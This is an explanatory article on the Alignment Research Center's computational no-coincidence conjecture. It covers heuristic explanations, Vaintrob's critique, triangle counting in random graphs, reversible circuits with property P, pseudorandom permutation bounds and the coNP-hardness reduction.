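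The main unsolved case is trained networks. In a random network the low-order cumulants are the largest, so the algorithm can ignore the rest, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but had not solved the problem. It compares the general task to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step would be updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cryptographic methods might be able to scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its weights would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do, so ARC wants to build the explanation during training.

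There is also no settled way to represent such an explanation. The 2026 overview favours some form of compression, arguing that whatever makes an object unusual should also allow a shorter description of it. It concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### Vaintrob's criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, left unconvinced that its research had a single subject. He agreed that presuming independence often gives good guesses about prime numbers and is often a good approximation in statistical models of the world. But he took this as a sign that simple models often work, which he didn't think called for a theory. ARC wanted a formal language that would include both proofs and statistical estimates. Vaintrob accused ARC of a motte-and-bailey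 fallacy, making an ambitious claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argued that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but nobody concludes that it is the cornerstone of a theory uniting the two fields.

He partly withdrew the criticism soon after ARC published the conjecture. After talking with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and thinking further, he concluded that he had overlooked the role of the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit has a long input and a five-bit output, and never outputs 00000. A random function would almost certainly output 00000 on some input, so the principle implies that there is a reason the circuit doesn't. One possible reason is that the circuit's last step sets the final bit to 1, which amounts to a short proof. Another might be that the final bit depends on only three of the input bits, since a random function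 of three bits always equals 1 with probability 1 in 256. This second reason is statistical, because it makes the absence of 00000 mildly unlikely instead of astronomically unlikely.

A circuit might also output 0 because one of its components tests instances of the Riemann Hypothesis and the hypothesis is true. Explaining that circuit would mean settling a question in number theory. Vaintrob concluded that if surprising behaviour in circuits always has a reason, a theory of those reasons has to include both proofs and statistical models. He had thought this link between logic and statistics was missing.

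He kept some of his objections. He expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to turn out false or unprovable, because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour behind a secret key, or because some true statements have no proof, as Gödel showed. He considers the twin primes a misleading introduction to the subject, especially for mathematicians, since the theorems number theorists have proved about them do not resemble the combinations of simple logical and statistical steps that ARC has in mind. He also thought ARC did not yet have results strong enough to show that heuristic arguments were a productive field, and advised it to spend less effort on universal questions and more on particular systems.

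ARC's later work on random MLPs is the kind of research he recommended, and it produced a clear result. It does not settle his original doubt, because the algorithm for random networks uses only the statistical half of the theory and receives no proofs or advice about the particular network it is given. To test whether logic and statistics combine, ARC would need to match sampling on circuits or networks that contain both accidental and deliberate structure. Trained networks are the most important case of this kind, and ARC has not yet solved them.

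## Simpler settings that were tried first

To state the no-coincidence principle exactly, ARC asked for a verifier with advice, which is an easier goal than a heuristic estimator because it only has to accept or reject. The statement also needs a distribution of random objects and a coincidence, meaning a property so unlikely under that distribution that no object should have it by luck. The claim is that every object with the property has some advice that makes the verifier accept, while for nearly all random objects no such advice exists. The verifier may accept some objects that lack the property, as long as such objects are rare under the distribution.

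### Counting triangles

ARC first tried this with graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of them. The random graphs here have three groups of n vertices each, and each of the 3n² possible edges between different groups appears independently with probability p, where p is about 1/√n. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, with all three edges between them present.

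If n = 10,000 and p = 1/100, then about 3 million of the 300 million possible edges appear. There are n³ = 10¹² possible triangles, and each appears with probability p³, or one in a million, so we expect a million triangles. In general, the expected number is n³p³, which equals n^1.5 when p = 1/√n.

The variance is also of order n^1.5. Pairs of triangles with no common edge are independent, so they add nothing to it. Each possible triangle contributes about p³ on its own, for a total of n^1.5. Two triangles that share an edge have five edges between them, so each such pair contributes about p⁵. There are about 3n⁴ of these pairs, counting both orders, and they add 3n^1.5. The standard deviation is therefore about 2n^0.75, or 2,000 triangles when n = 10,000.

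ARC counts it as an outrageous coincidence if a graph has on the order of n^(1.75+ε) triangles or more, for any fixed ε > 0. This exceeds the mean by about n^(1+ε)/2 standard deviations. If the number of triangles were normally distributed, the probability of such an excess would be roughly e^(−n^(2+2ε)/8). There are 2^(3n²) possible graphs, but n^(2+2ε) eventually outgrows any multiple of n², so for large n we would not expect any of them to reach the threshold by chance.

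A merely rare property would not be enough, because some objects would have it by luck, for no reason. Two early attempts in *refuting NCP* (no-coincidence principle), a set of informal notes responding to ARC's drafts, make this mistake. In one, the coincidence is that a formula is unsatisfiable, under any distribution that makes this uncommon. Both attempts were later marked in the notes as not counting. The low probability has to come from a heuristic estimate, and the objects that need explaining are those that have the property despite the estimate.

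Some graphs exceed the triangle threshold. Suppose n = 10,000 and each group is split into 100 blocks of 100 vertices, with each vertex joined to every vertex in the same-numbered blocks of the other two groups. Each vertex then has 100 neighbours in each of the other groups, and the graph has 3 million edges, both of which are typical of a random graph. But each set of three matching blocks contains 100³ triangles, so the graph has 100 million triangles, compared with about 1 million in a typical random graph.

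ARC found that a no-coincidence principle holds in this setting. The verifier receives the graph as a list of edges, along with advice at most proportional in length to that list, and runs in linear time. Every sufficiently large graph above the threshold has advice that makes the verifier accept, and the probability that a random graph has any such advice tends to zero.

The time limit matters because a polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles itself and ignore the advice. Linear time is a real restriction for general graphs. According to *Triangle Detection in H-Free Graphs* (2025), detecting even one triangle is arguably the simplest graph problem with no known linear-time algorithm.

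### Why an excess of triangles can always be explained

One proof uses matrices. Let A be the n × n matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins vertex i of the first group to vertex j of the second, and a 0 otherwise. Define B the same way for the second and third groups, and C for the third and first. The product of the entries A_ij, B_jk and C_ki is 1 if vertices i, j and k form a triangle and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these products over all i, j and k is the number of triangles. This sum is the trace of the matrix ABC, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

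The verifier first counts each vertex's neighbours in each of the other groups, where a vertex typically has about √n. If any count is less than half or more than twice that number, the verifier accepts immediately, since this almost never happens in a large random graph. The rest of the proof deals with the remaining graphs.

Let J be the matrix whose entries are all 1, and let A′ = A − pJ, so that A′ records how the edges between the first two groups depart from their average. The number of triangles then splits into two parts:

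tr(ABC) = p·tr(JBC) + tr(A′BC).

The trace of JBC counts the two-edge paths that run from the second group to the first through the third. Multiplying it by p estimates the number of triangles as if the edges between the first two groups were independent of those paths. Each of the n vertices in the third group lies on at most 2√n × 2√n = 4n paths, so this estimate is at most 4n^1.5. That is far below the threshold, so almost all the triangles must come from the second part, tr(A′BC).

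The size of the second part depends on σ, the largest singular value of A′. This is the maximum of the sum of u_i A′_ij v_j over all i and j, where u and v are each a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. By a standard inequality, tr(A′BC) is at most σ × √(b × c), where b and c are the numbers of 1s in B and C. Both b and c are at most 2n^1.5, so if the graph has n^(1.75+ε) triangles, σ must be at least about n^(0.25+ε)/2. For a random graph, σ is only about 2n^0.25.

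The advice consists of the lists u and v that achieve σ, rounded to a modest number of digits. The verifier sums u_i v_j over the edges between the first two groups, subtracts p times the product of the sums of u and v, and accepts if the result is above n^(0.25+ε/2). This takes linear time because the verifier uses each edge only once. No advice can make it accept a typical random graph, since no choice of u and v gives a result above σ.

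In the example with blocks, let u and v be 1/10 for the vertices of one pair of matching blocks and 0 elsewhere. The 10,000 edges between these blocks contribute 1/100 each, for a total of 100, and the correction subtracts 1, leaving 99. The maximum for a random graph of this size is about 20. The correction is needed because a random graph would otherwise also score about 100, using lists in which every entry is the same.

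Triangles allow a simpler proof with shorter advice. If a graph has n^(1.75+ε) triangles, each using one of the n vertices in the third group, then some vertex in that group belongs to at least n^(0.75+ε) of them. In a random graph, every vertex belongs to about √n triangles. The advice therefore only needs to name one vertex, and the verifier counts the edges between that vertex's neighbours, again in linear time. *refuting NCP* mentions a "pigeon argument" in ARC's draft, which is probably this use of the pigeonhole principle.

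The notes also question whether the advice is needed. They describe an algorithm that accepts if any vertex has far too many neighbours, and otherwise counts the triangles by checking every pair of neighbours of every vertex. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about n² steps, which is more than the n^1.5 or so needed to read the list of edges but about the same as reading a full table of possible edges. A verifier that can make random choices doesn't need advice even in linear time. After the check on neighbours, no vertex belongs to more than 4n triangles, so a graph above the threshold must have at least on the order of n^(0.75+ε) vertices that belong to far too many. Testing about n^0.25 random vertices of the third group will almost certainly find one.

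To make better use of the advice, the notes propose having it list many triangles that share one vertex, with the verifier checking only a few randomly chosen entries. They then dismiss this variant as the wrong kind of problem. Showing that a graph has many triangles means showing that something exists, as a certificate for an NP problem does. The difficult cases for a no-coincidence principle are more like coNP, where the claim is that something does not exist.

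### Polygons and permanents

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with k sides. The graph has k groups of n vertices arranged in a ring, with edges only between neighbouring groups, and a polygon visits each group once and returns to its starting vertex. If the matrices A₁, A₂, …, A_k record the edges between successive groups around the ring, the number of polygons is the trace of A₁A₂…A_k, so the matrix approach still applies.

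They also proved a version for permanents of matrices. Computing a permanent exactly is #P-hard, so a quantity can be hard to compute without its coincidences being hard to explain.

ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough, because the principle was true in them for a fairly uninteresting reason. For triangles, one kind of advice is enough for every graph above the threshold, however the excess arose. A trained neural network could have many kinds of structure, and ARC wanted a setting that allowed for this variety, so it turned to circuits, which can carry out any finite calculation.

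### Circuits that always output 1

ARC's first version for circuits concerned ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input, which a random function does with probability 1 in 2^(2ⁿ). The conjecture was that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every circuit with this property when given suitable advice of polynomial length, while for 99% of random circuits no advice makes it accept. Polynomial time is a reasonable limit because nobody knows a polynomial-time way to check that all 2ⁿ inputs give 1.

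The first problem the Alignment Research Center found with this version is that deep random circuits tend to be constant. In the worst case, this makes the conjecture trivially false. The verifier must accept every circuit that always outputs 1, given the right advice, and reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice, which is impossible if more than 1% of random circuits always output 1.

How often random circuits are constant depends on their gates. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, studied circuits in which each gate takes its inputs from randomly chosen gates in the layer before. They calculated which functions these circuits compute as the width and number of layers become very large. If every gate is an AND gate, or every gate is an OR gate, the circuits all compute a single function. Deep random ReLU networks whose output is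 converted to one bit compute only constant functions. With majority gates, which output whichever value most of their inputs have, every Boolean function becomes equally likely if the first layer also has access to the negated inputs and the constants 0 and 1.

Random formulas show a similar division. In *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas*, Brodsky and Pippenger study formulas built by repeatedly combining independent random formulas with the same gate. With OR gates, the formulas settle on the OR of all the variables, or on the constant 1 if that constant is among the starting formulas. The OR is nearly constant, since it outputs 0 on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. They also cite an earlier theorem by Savický for starting formulas that include the variables, their negations and both constants. In that case, every function becomes equally likely if the gate outputs 1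 for exactly half of its possible inputs and is not simply an XOR of them. In almost all the cases Brodsky and Pippenger study, the formulas approach their limiting behaviour within a depth proportional to log n.

A careful choice of gates might therefore produce random circuits that behave like random functions. The result of Mozeika and colleagues does not settle this for ARC's purposes, because it keeps the number of inputs fixed while the width and depth grow without limit. ARC needs circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs.

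Even with a suitable distribution, the conjecture has another problem. The verifier can ignore the advice, run the circuit on seven fixed inputs, and accept if it outputs 1 every time. It accepts every circuit that always outputs 1, and it accepts a random function with probability 1 in 128, which is below 1%. The conjecture would then be true without the verifier examining the circuit's structure. ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids generalising from a few examples in this way, but the conjecture doesn't include that rule, and ARC changed the coincidence rather than adding it.

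### Circuits that never output all zeros

The next version concerned circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits. The coincidence was that no input produces an all-zero output. With n = 10 there are about a million inputs and 1,024 possible outputs, so a random function would give all zeros on about 1,024 inputs. The probability that a random function never gives all zeros is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

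Sampling does not help the verifier here. When n = 100, a random function outputs all zeros on about one input in 10³⁰, so running a circuit on a billion inputs would almost certainly find no such output, whether or not one exists. The verifier has to rely on the circuit's structure and the advice.

The advice may give a statistical reason, which Vaintrob treats in *steelmanning heuristic arguments* as a restricted distribution of circuits from which the given circuit might have come. Suppose that n = 256 and that every output bit, like the final bit in his five-bit example, depends on only three input bits. Each output bit then has a 1 in 256 chance of always being 1. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is always 1, in which case the circuit never outputs all zeros. Advice that lists the three input bits each output bit depends on therefore raises the estimated probability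 that the circuit never outputs all zeros from e^(−2²⁵⁶) to more than 60%.

The problem with random circuits remained, because a constant circuit also has the new property unless its output is all zeros. Changing the coincidence cannot fix this, because the problem comes from the distribution of circuits. ARC therefore used a similar coincidence with reversible circuits, which, as far as ARC knows, avoid both problems.

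## What the conjecture states

The computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n wires, where n is any positive whole number. Such a circuit permutes the 2³ⁿ possible strings of 3n bits. The Alignment Research Center defines a property P that a circuit C has if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

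1. For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence, and the advice stands in for the reason behind it.

### Property P

In the smallest case, n = 1, the circuit has three wires, and four of its eight inputs end in a zero: 000, 010, 100 and 110. For the circuit to have property P, it must map these four inputs to 001, 011, 101 and 111 in some order. A circuit that only flips the last bit has the property, and a circuit that does nothing lacks it.

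Cryptographers study the same kind of coincidence. Carolan and Poremba (2024), in *Quantum One-Wayness of the Single-Round Sponge with Invertible Permutations*, consider permutations of 2n-bit strings and look for a "zero pair", an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. A circuit has property P if it has no zero pairs.

A single zero pair shows that a circuit lacks P, and anyone can check it by running the circuit once. There is no equally simple way to show that a circuit has P. When n = 100, for example, the circuit has 300 wires, and 2²⁰⁰ inputs end in 100 zeros, far too many to try.

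### What the verifier has to do

One verifier V must work for circuits of every size, but the advice can be different for each circuit. V must run in time polynomial in the size of C, so it can run C on many inputs, but not on all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros unless the size of C is exponential in n. The conjecture allows advice of any polynomial length, though ARC thinks quasi-linear length (proportional to the size of C, up to logarithmic factors) is probably enough. The conjecture places no limit on how hard the advice can be to find.

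Either condition is easy to meet on its own, since a verifier that accepts everything meets the first and one that rejects everything meets the second. Testing random inputs fails, as it did for circuits that never output all zeros. When n is large, V would almost never find a zero pair, so it would accept nearly every random circuit.

As in the simpler settings, V may also accept some circuits that lack P, as long as they are rare. Replacing 99% with 100% would remove this tolerance and make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP.

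ARC admits that the formal statement is weaker than what it wants, which is a verifier whose advice describes structure in the circuit. The two conditions do not require the advice to do this.

### Random circuits and the choice of gates

The second condition depends on how a random circuit is defined. ARC thinks the exact distribution probably matters little, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well, but it gives one example. In this example, a circuit has n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires at random into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group. Each gate is drawn uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three-bit strings. For n = 10, a random circuit has 100 layers of 10 gates on 30 wires.

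The conjecture would be trivial if gates had only two wires. For earlier work on random reversible circuits, ARC refers readers to *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025), in which Gay, He and colleagues note that two-wire gates produce only affine permutations. In an affine permutation, each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. Finding a zero pair in such a circuit means solving n linear equations in 2n unknown bits, which is quick. V could therefore decide whether the circuit has P without using the advice.

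The conjecture would also be trivial for circuits made only of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit only when the first two are both 1, so it leaves three zeros unchanged. Any circuit made of these gates therefore sends the all-zero input to the all-zero output. This is a zero pair, so no such circuit has property P. The first condition then holds automatically, and a verifier that rejects everything satisfies the conjecture. ARC's distribution avoids the problem because a random bijection on three bits sends 000 to 000 with probability only 1/8.

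The phrase "random Toffoli circuits" can be misleading, because some researchers use "Toffoli" for a larger family of gates. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (Canetti, Chamon and colleagues) applies the name to any gate that computes some function of two bits and XORs the result onto a third. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) lists "Toffoli" as one of several names for this family. Half of the 16 functions of two bits output 1 when both bits are 0, so a random circuit of these gates has no special tendency to preserve the all-zero input. Gay and colleagues prove their main result for this family as well as for arbitrary three-bit gates.

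### The chance of P for a random permutation

To estimate how surprising P is, ARC treats a random circuit as a random permutation of all 2³ⁿ strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and the output of each one also ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On average there are therefore 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ zero pairs. If we presume that the outputs are independent, the probability that there are none is

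(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The outputs are not quite independent, because a permutation never gives the same output twice. The exact probability comes from counting sets. The outputs of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros form a random set of 2²ⁿ strings, and P holds if this set contains none of the 2²ⁿ strings that end in n zeros. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability is

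C(2³ⁿ − 2²ⁿ, 2²ⁿ) / C(2³ⁿ, 2²ⁿ).

For n = 1 this probability is C(4, 4)/C(8, 4), or 1 in 70. For n = 2 it is C(48, 16)/C(64, 16), which is about 0.0046, or 1 in 217. For n = 3 it is about 1 in 9,500. The approximation e^(−2ⁿ) gives 1 in 7, 1 in 55 and 1 in 2,981 for these cases. It is too high because each output that avoids the strings ending in n zeros leaves a slightly larger proportion of them among the remaining strings, so the next output is more likely to be one of them. As n grows, the exact probability approaches e^(−2ⁿ − 1), which is lower than the approximation by a factor of about 2.7. That difference hardly matters when the probability for n = 10 is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

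The conjecture has to be about large n because it fails for n = 1. In that case, ARC's random circuit is a single gate in a single layer, which is a random permutation of three-bit strings. About 1.4% of these circuits (1 in 70) have P, and V must accept all of them, so V cannot reject 99% of the circuits.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, avoids this problem by slightly weakening the second condition so that it applies only to random circuits that lack P. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied that the two versions are equivalent if the fraction of random circuits with P tends to zero, and that he would accept either. If it did not, he added, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

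### Why no large circuit should have P by luck

Hilton gives an example of a coincidence that needs no reason. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of having some property, about 10 will have it. ARC chose P to meet the same stricter standard as the triangle threshold, so that we would not expect any circuit to have P by luck.

We can check this for ARC's distribution by counting its circuits. There are (3n)!/(6ⁿ n!) ways to divide a layer's wires into groups and (8!)ⁿ ways to choose its gates. A circuit has n² layers, so the number of circuits is the product of these two numbers raised to the power n². Multiplying the number of circuits by e^(−2ⁿ) gives the number we would expect to have P by chance, which is tiny once 2ⁿ is well above the natural logarithm of the number of circuits.

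| n | Natural logarithm of the number of circuits | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,768 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 52,519 | 32,768 |
| 16 | 64,258 | 65,536 |
| 17 | 77,661 | 131,072 |
| 20 | 129,020 | 1,048,576 |

The logarithm grows only slightly faster than n³, so 2ⁿ exceeds it from n = 16 onward. For n = 10, vast numbers of circuits should have P by chance. For n = 16, the expected number is already below e^(−1,200), and it falls extremely fast as n grows. If the estimate is right, any circuit of this kind with n ≥ 16 that has P must have some special structure.

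The first condition also covers circuits with far more than n² layers, and with enough gates some circuits could again satisfy P by chance. This isn't a problem for the conjecture, because V can check P directly for these circuits, without any advice. There are enough circuits to offset a probability of e^(−2ⁿ) only when they have roughly 2ⁿ gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of inputs ending in n zeros is 2²ⁿ, which is then only about the square of the number of gates, so running the circuit on all of them takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit. V can also check the small cases in the table directly. When n = 10, for example, there are only about a million inputs to try.

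### How closely random circuits resemble random permutations

This argument treats a random circuit as a random permutation, which ARC points out cannot be literally correct. There are only exponentially many circuits of polynomial size, and some of them have P, so the real probability must be much higher than e^(−2ⁿ).

The last wire in ARC's distribution gives a rough lower bound on the probability that a random circuit has P. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 576 leave that wire's bit unchanged whatever the other two wires carry, and another 576 always flip it. Each layer therefore has a 1 in 35 chance of either always preserving the bit or always flipping it. The chance that all n² layers do so is 35^(−n²), and in half of these cases the number of flips is odd. The last bit then always changes, so an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in a 1, and P holds. For n = 10, this gives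 a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵⁵, compared with 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for a random permutation. The circuits counted here have a simple reason for having P, so they fit the conjecture. ARC needs random circuits to behave like random permutations apart from cases like these.

#### The pseudorandom permutation conjecture

To support its estimate, ARC cites a conjecture that random reversible circuits of depth about n, ignoring logarithmic factors, are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm that can query the permutation on inputs of its choice can distinguish it from a truly random one with more than negligible success. Canetti and colleagues trace the general idea, that random reversible circuits of some polynomial size are pseudorandom permutations, to a 1996 paper by Gowers, where it is implicit. Gowers, who later proposed the no-coincidence principle, chose his gates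 from all permutations of the values on three wires, as ARC does.

The specific depth comes from a conjecture about a much weaker kind of randomness. A distribution over permutations is ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for any k distinct inputs, the probability of any event involving their outputs is within ε of its probability under a random permutation. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that any permutation built by composing reversible gates is pseudorandom if it is 4-wise independent with an error exponentially small in the number of wires. He and O'Donnell proved that circuits of depth about n are this close to 4-wise independent, so they would be pseudorandom if the conjecture holds. Gay and colleagues add that all known efficient attacks on such permutations fail once 4-wise independence holds.

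Although Hilton calls the rarity of P "a very weak consequence" of the pseudorandom permutation conjecture, it does not follow from the conjecture in its usual form, because polynomial-time tests cannot detect whether a permutation has any zero pairs. A random permutation of 3n bits has about 2ⁿ zero pairs among 2²ⁿ candidates, so finding one takes about 2ⁿ tries, and a test that makes only polynomially many will almost certainly find none.

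Carolan and Poremba construct a random permutation with no zero pairs. They start with a permutation that leaves the first half of a string alone and flips every bit in the second half, so it has no zero pairs. They then apply one random shuffle before it and another after it. Each shuffle rearranges the strings ending in n zeros among themselves and the other strings among themselves. The result still has no zero pairs but is otherwise completely random. They prove that even a quantum algorithm needs a very large number of queries to distinguish a random permutation with no zero pairs from one with some fixed number of them. For a random permutation of 2n bits, an algorithm making T queries finds a zero pair with probability at most of order T²/2ⁿ.

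The same recipe works for 3n bits if the middle step flips only the last n. Replacing the random shuffles with efficient pseudorandom ones would give a family of circuits that all have P and still pass every polynomial-time test of this kind. So P need not be rare in a family of circuits that is pseudorandom in the usual sense.

A stronger form of pseudorandomness, in which random circuits also pass tests that run for somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, would be enough to show that P is rare among them. One such test tries 10 × 2ⁿ random inputs ending in n zeros and looks for a zero pair. It almost always finds one in a random permutation and never finds one in a circuit with P. If even 1% of random circuits had P, this test would distinguish random circuits from random permutations.

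#### What pairwise independence proves

The weaker notion of k-wise independence turns out to be more useful here, because researchers have proved it for several kinds of random circuit and it limits the probability of P directly. The case k = 2 is enough. Let Z be the number of zero pairs in a random circuit. Its average depends only on where single inputs go, and its variance depends only on where pairs of inputs go. If every pair behaves as it would under a random permutation, then Z has average 2ⁿ and a variance slightly below 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality says that the probability of Z being 0 is at most the variance divided by the square of the average. This gives

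Pr(P) ≤ 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ.

The circuits are only approximately pairwise independent, and an error of ε on each of the 2⁴ⁿ pairs of inputs could change the variance by up to about 2⁴ⁿε. Gay and colleagues prove that circuits on m wires, with alternating layers of random gates on neighbouring wires, are 2^(−mk)-approximately k-wise independent at a depth of m × k², ignoring logarithmic factors. With m = 3n and k = 2, the error is 2^(−6n), which changes the variance by at most about 2^(−2n). The bound of 2⁻ⁿ therefore holds almost unchanged at a depth of about n. For n = 7, the bound is below 1%. It is much weaker than the estimate of e^(−2ⁿ), but it does not depend on any unproved assumption.

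Using 4-wise independence and fourth powers instead of squares improves the bound to about 3 × 2^(−2n), and larger values of k improve it further.

The main theorem in the same paper is less convenient for this purpose. It shows that circuits with wires arranged in a square grid reach k-wise independence at a depth of only √m × k³, ignoring logarithmic factors, which makes them attractive for encryption hardware. But the error is 2^(−√m × k), which for k = 2 is far too large to control 2⁴ⁿ pairs. Making the error small enough would require raising k to around √n, which brings the depth back up to about n².

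These theorems concern gates in fixed positions, whereas ARC's circuits connect wires at random. Gretta, He and Pelecanos (2024), in *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities*, studied gates on randomly chosen wires. They proved that about nk × log(1/ε) gates are enough, again ignoring logarithmic factors, for k up to 2^(n/50) on n wires. With k = 2 and an error small enough for the argument above, this is about n² gates, and ARC's circuits have n³. Their result still does not exactly fit ARC's circuits, because they add gates one at a time and choose them only from the wider Toffoli family, while ARC uses full layers and all 40,320 gates.

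Under ARC's distribution, a single layer turns any fixed input into a uniformly random string, because each gate sends its three bits to a random triple. The average number of zero pairs is therefore exactly 2ⁿ. It remains to show that two different inputs do not stay too similar. If two inputs differ on only one wire, the gate on that wire makes them differ in one of seven equally likely ways, three of which again involve a single wire. The chance that they differ on exactly one wire after each of the n² layers is (3/7)^(n²), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10³⁷. Mixing could fail in other ways, so this is not a full proof, but it suggests that n² layers are more than enough.

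### What the advice can look like

The simplest example of a circuit with P is one that flips every bit. ARC describes it as 3n NOT gates side by side, which fit into one layer of n three-wire gates. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. The advice could name the last wire, and V could then check that this wire passes through one NOT gate and nothing else, which amounts to a short proof that P holds.

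The same kind of advice works for messier circuits. Suppose the last wire passes through a NOT gate, no other gate changes it, and the rest of the circuit consists of a huge number of random gates. Those gates can't affect the last bit, so P still holds and V doesn't need to analyze them. V can accept all such circuits without breaking the second condition, because the calculation above shows that random circuits flip their last wire this way rarely enough.

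ARC's second example gives only a statistical reason. Take a circuit whose gates never touch the first n wires and have no apparent structure on the remaining 2n. The first n bits no longer matter, so what counts is the permutation of the other 2n bits. Now only 2ⁿ inputs end in n zeros instead of 2²ⁿ, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The average number of zero pairs falls from 2ⁿ to 1, and the probability that there are none is

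(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e,

or about 37%. This is the setting that Carolan and Poremba study, and it also shows why ARC uses 3n wires. With only 2n wires, a random permutation would have P more than a third of the time, and there would be no coincidence to explain.

About 37% of the circuits that leave the first n wires unchanged have P, and the first condition requires V to accept them. Their structure doesn't seem to distinguish them from the rest, and searching for a zero pair could mean trying up to 2ⁿ inputs. ARC concludes that the unchanged wires should be enough for V to accept a circuit. V will then also accept the other 63%, which lack P. ARC regards such false positives as inevitable.

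Circuits like these are extremely rare. In ARC's distribution, a gate has a 1 in 70 chance of leaving a given wire unchanged whatever the other wires carry. For n = 10, the chance that all 100 layers do this to one particular wire is less than 1 in 10¹⁸⁴. V could therefore accept every circuit of this kind and still easily reject 99% of random circuits.

The advice has to show that the gates neither read nor change the first n wires. Showing that the wires are unchanged is not enough, because a gate can read a wire without changing it, as a Toffoli gate does with its first two bits. If the gates read the first n wires, each of the 2ⁿ settings of those wires could select a different permutation of the other 2n bits. Each permutation would have about a 1/e chance of having no zero pairs, and P requires that none of them have any. The probability of P would then be about (1/e)^(2ⁿ) = e^(−2ⁿ),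 the same as for a circuit with no structure.

V must also accept some circuits whose structure makes P only slightly less surprising. Let n = 100, so that the circuit has 300 wires and 10,000 layers, and suppose that the gates ignore 80 of the first 200 wires and have no other apparent structure. The other 220 wires have 2¹²⁰ inputs ending in 100 zeros, and each has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of belonging to a zero pair. The average number of zero pairs is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the probability of P is about e^(−1,000,000). This is much larger than e^(−2¹⁰⁰), but still tiny for any one circuit. However, there are more than e^(13,000,000) circuits of this kind, so an enormous number of them should satisfy P by chance, and V must accept them all.

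Advice that identifies the 80 untouched wires would be enough here, even though P remains extremely unlikely given that advice. A verifier therefore has to account for how rare the structure is among random circuits, as well as how probable the advice makes P, since a rare enough structure is safe to accept. The rarity is easy to calculate for some kinds of structure, such as untouched wires. The conjecture is that one polynomial-time verifier can account for this rarity for every kind of structure that lets a circuit have P.

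## How the conjecture relates to NP versus coNP

ARC describes its conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. The two are related because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard, but the conjecture lets V wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think NP = coNP is false, but they think the conjecture is true.

### Turning formulas into reversible circuits

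ARC proves the hardness by translating questions about ordinary circuits into questions about P. Let C be a Boolean circuit with n input bits and one output bit. Split a 3n-bit string into three n-bit strings x, y and z, and define C′ as follows:

- If C(x) = 1, then C′ leaves the whole string unchanged.
- If C(x) = 0, then C′ leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z.

Applying C′ twice restores the original string, so C′ is a permutation.

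Property P concerns only inputs in which z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1 for some x, then C′ sends any such input with that x to itself, which is a zero pair, so C′ lacks P. If C(x) = 0 for every x, then C′ always turns the zeros of z into ones, so C′ has P. C′ therefore has P exactly when C is unsatisfiable. The Alignment Research Center's footnote on this reduction mistakenly has "satisfiable" here, which would make P NP-hard instead of coNP-hard.

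The formulas from the background section are examples of both cases. The seven-clause formula is true only when all three variables are true, so C′ sends 111000000 to itself and lacks P. No assignment makes the eight-clause formula true, so C′ turns the last three zeros of every relevant input into ones and has P.

The remaining step is to build C′ out of reversible gates. Computing C(x) produces intermediate results, and a reversible circuit cannot overwrite other values to store them. *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to add spare wires that start at 0.

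In some problems, the spare wires aren't guaranteed to start at 0. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* studies one such problem, in which two circuits are equivalent only if they agree on every input, whatever values the spare wires start with. Its proof uses Barrington's theorem, which lets a circuit evaluate a formula by repeatedly rearranging five wires. The proof orders the steps so that they cancel if an extra control wire starts with the wrong value.

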